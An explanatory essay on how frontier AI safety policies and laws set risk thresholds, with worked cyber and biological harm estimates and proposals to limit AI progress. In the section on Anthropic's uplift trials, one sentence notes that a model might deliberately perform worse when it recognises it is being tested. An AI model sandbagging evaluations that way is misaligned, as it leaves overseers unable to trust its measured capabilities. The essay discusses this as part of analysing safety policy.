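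A few of these thresholds contain numbers, but none of the numbers is a probability of harm. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. If the chance of such an attack were 1 in 10,000 a year, a reader who considers a 10% increase significant would allow an extra risk of up to about 1 in 100,000 a year, while one who considers only a doubling significant would allow up to about 1 in 10,000.

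OpenAI acts before it has proof that a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Developers can also rewrite a threshold once their models reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, read literally, its threshold for novel weapons already applied to "many models". It thought the literal reading poorly matched the risk it had in mind, and changed the wording in May. The new wording is more precise, but a probability set in advance by a regulator would at least make any later loosening obvious.

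### Tolerance in words

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria call for a risk tolerance that combines a probability with a severity. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining one, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The assessors work at SaferAI and used a benchmark by Campos and colleagues, some of whom are also assessors, so the scores measure agreement with one view of good practice. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which still gives no probability.

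Anthropic now also publishes risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that hidden, severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely", and that developers or safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.) Such words can cover very different numbers. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the remaining risk is

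0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 1 in 250.

If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000, the remaining risk is 1 in 25,000.

Verbal ratings can still record a change, and outsiders can dispute them. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research.

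### Marginal risk

In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

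The policy now lets Anthropic justify a decision partly by marginal risk, which is the risk the decision adds to the unavoidable risk from other AI systems. If Anthropic uses this argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and report what it has done to warn the public. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

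Marginal risks need not add up to the total risk. Suppose that three developers offer equally capable models and that an attacker needs only one of them. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year if any of the models is available, and zero if none is. Withdrawing just one model would not change that chance, so each developer's marginal risk is zero, although together the three cause the entire risk. By contrast, when regulators apportion a limit, the shares must add up to no more than that limit.

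The baseline can also rise. If one developer weakens its safeguards and the yearly risk doubles to 2 in 1,000, the other two can weaken theirs equally without adding risk, because attackers already have an easier option. The higher risk then becomes the new baseline. After five doublings, the risk would be 32 in 1,000, or about 1 in 31 a year. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards in this way.

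A baseline with a fixed date prevents the drift. OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards that it cannot match. Both promises depend on how much Anthropic knows about its competitors.

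### What the law fixes

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable probability for such an event. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, so a developer with a vague framework has fewer specific commitments it can be fined for breaking. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they set their own criteria for accepting a risk.

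HSE's criterion for major industrial sites covers accidents of almost the same size, 50 or more deaths, but also sets a maximum frequency of once in 5,000 years. If legislators applied that limit to each of five AI developers, they would permit one catastrophe every 1,000 years between them. HSE's figure is based on ministers' judgment of the risk at Canvey Island, and legislators would need to make a comparable judgment about AI.

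The word "catastrophic" also covers different events in law and in company policy. Anthropic uses it for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses the legal definition in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under California law but fall below Anthropic's thresholds.

### From scenarios to expected harm

Some researchers try to estimate the risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues describe work by Wisakanto and others (2025), who adapted methods of identifying and analysing risks from nuclear power and aviation to AI. This is the tradition of the *Reactor Safety Study*. Murray and others (2025) proposed six steps in *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling*:

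1. Define scenarios by attacker, target and method.
2. Build a model of how each scenario leads to harm.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as test scores.
5. Estimate how much AI at that level changes the model's inputs.
6. Combine the scenarios into an overall risk.

For the fifth step, experts revise their estimates over several rounds, and language models can simulate additional experts. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the estimated ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

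In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, Wilber Sean Anterola and three co-authors applied these steps to cyberattacks and biological weapons, though without the random draws. They calculate harm for each kind of attack as

**expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.**

### The cyber calculation

Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this cost among ten kinds of attack and estimated how many extra attempts a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would cause if anyone could use it. The table shows four of the ten.

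| Kind of attack | Attempts without AI | Extra attempts | Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
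| Unknown software flaws used against well-defended targets | 2,500 | 5% | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| All ten kinds | | | | | $67.9 billion |

Only the 60 percent comes from a test of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute had the model attack a simulated company network, and it completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues assumed the other inputs and adjusted them to fit the $500 billion total.

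They compared the result with $1 billion, the amount of damage in SB 53, for different ways of releasing the model.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, on their own computers (open weights) | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

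Safeguards on a public model would have to reduce the harm by a factor of about 68, leaving 1.5 percent of it. Process engineers calculate a required risk reduction factor in the same way, but they have failure data for their valves and sensors. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the reductions in this table are guesses.

The total also depends little on the ability that the institute tested. By this calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, nearly 50 times the benchmark, because most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and other common attacks. The benchmark is a poor match, since SB 53 refers to damage from a single incident, while the calculation adds up millions of small losses over a year.

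Other choices affect the estimate as much. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of a network attack gives a success rate of 8.4 percent, a seventh of the test result. At that rate, ransomware against large companies would add $1.7 billion in harm instead of $12 billion. The calculation also counts AI's help only in extra attempts, which lowers the estimate. If AI also raised existing attackers' success rate from 50 to 60 percent, the added harm in this row would be $32 billion. The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders, but even if AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from the common attacks, $30.7 billion would remain.

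Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget, a threshold not based on these dollar figures. To keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero. With the interval they chose, however, a single success is always enough. For example, one success in ten runs gives a lower end of 0.25 percent. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time therefore has a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and a 92 percent chance in 50.

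The threshold would still have made the companies more consistent. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs, and OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but the company had no cyber threshold, and its July policy still has none.

### Why biology gave no number

For biological weapons, researchers cannot measure any of the three inputs. Almost no one has attempted a sophisticated attack in modern times, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no record to check their estimates against.

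An attack also succeeds only if each of several stages does, and AI helps with some stages more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that planning succeeds 20 percent of the time and the practical work 1 time in 1,000. The attack then succeeds 1 time in 5,000. A model that raises the chance of successful planning to 80 percent quadruples the risk, but only to 1 in 1,250. Current tests mostly measure knowledge, although the practical stages keep the overall chance of success low. Those stages may become easier as laboratories automate their work, and a stage is easier than it looks if attackers have several ways to complete it. Three independent routes that each work 10 percent of the time give a 27 percent chance that at least one does.

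Anthropic's trials, in which people write plans with and without a model's help, come closest to a complete test. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4's help and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5's, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and published without confidence intervals, so the differences could be due to chance. A model might also perform worse because it recognises that it is being tested.

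Anterola and colleagues therefore say only that a biological threshold would need estimates, with ranges, of how much AI helps at each practical stage, and a rule based on the 90th percentile of the combined result.

### Limits on pace and capability

Automated AI research could worsen every other risk, but nobody can trace a single path from it to a particular harm. Developers therefore define their thresholds for it by the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's threshold is two years of normal progress in one year. OpenAI's is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating".

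Anterola and colleagues propose a common limit of five times the normal pace for three months. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds allow the same amount of extra progress:

(5 − 1) × 0.25 years = (2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year.

The proposed limit was tested on Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on an index of many benchmarks, 16 points above a Claude model released 134 days earlier. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the normal 16.4. This is below the limit, but a year at that pace would more than satisfy Anthropic's requirement of a doubling. A company could also lower the measured pace by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released the same model 134 days later, the pace would have been only 1.3 times normal.

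Anthropic's threshold requires that AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

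Anthropic's chief executive also wants to limit the pace of AI development directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that progress must slow so that risk prevention can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such work, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a fuller policy proposal is due in January 2027. Inspectors can easily check a waiting period, but whether 14 or 90 days is enough depends on what safety researchers can find and fix in that time.

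OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on capability on 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web. AI companies would agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

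Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected that using it as a measure would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. This training can make a model much better at a task without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

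Even with a perfect measure of capability, developers and regulators would need an estimate of how capability relates to harm. HSE could convert its risk limit for workers into a radiation dose because it had an estimate of how many cancers a given dose causes. No comparable estimate connects perplexity, or the pace of progress, to the probability of a catastrophe.

### Whether to wait for better estimates

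The case for waiting is that a poor number can be worse than none. Nearly any public model would fail the cyber calculation, and changing a few assumptions can move the result by billions of dollars, so companies would have a reason to look for assumptions that suit them. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on AI risks because the technology changes so fast. Anthropic largely abandoned fixed tests in 2024 because they could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early. Doubts about the calculations also kept the NRC from making its numeric objectives binding in 1990.

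But the NRC had published those objectives four years earlier, and analysts improved their methods while using them. Aviation regulators have likewise kept their limit despite the arbitrary assumption behind it. For biological weapons, better data may only ever come from the attacks that a limit is supposed to prevent. Companies could also make some of the missing commitments without better science. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. It would score only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that methods are least developed there.

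Delay also makes estimates outdated. The cyber calculation relied on models from April 2026, and by August OpenAI could no longer rule out that its next model had reached the Critical level.
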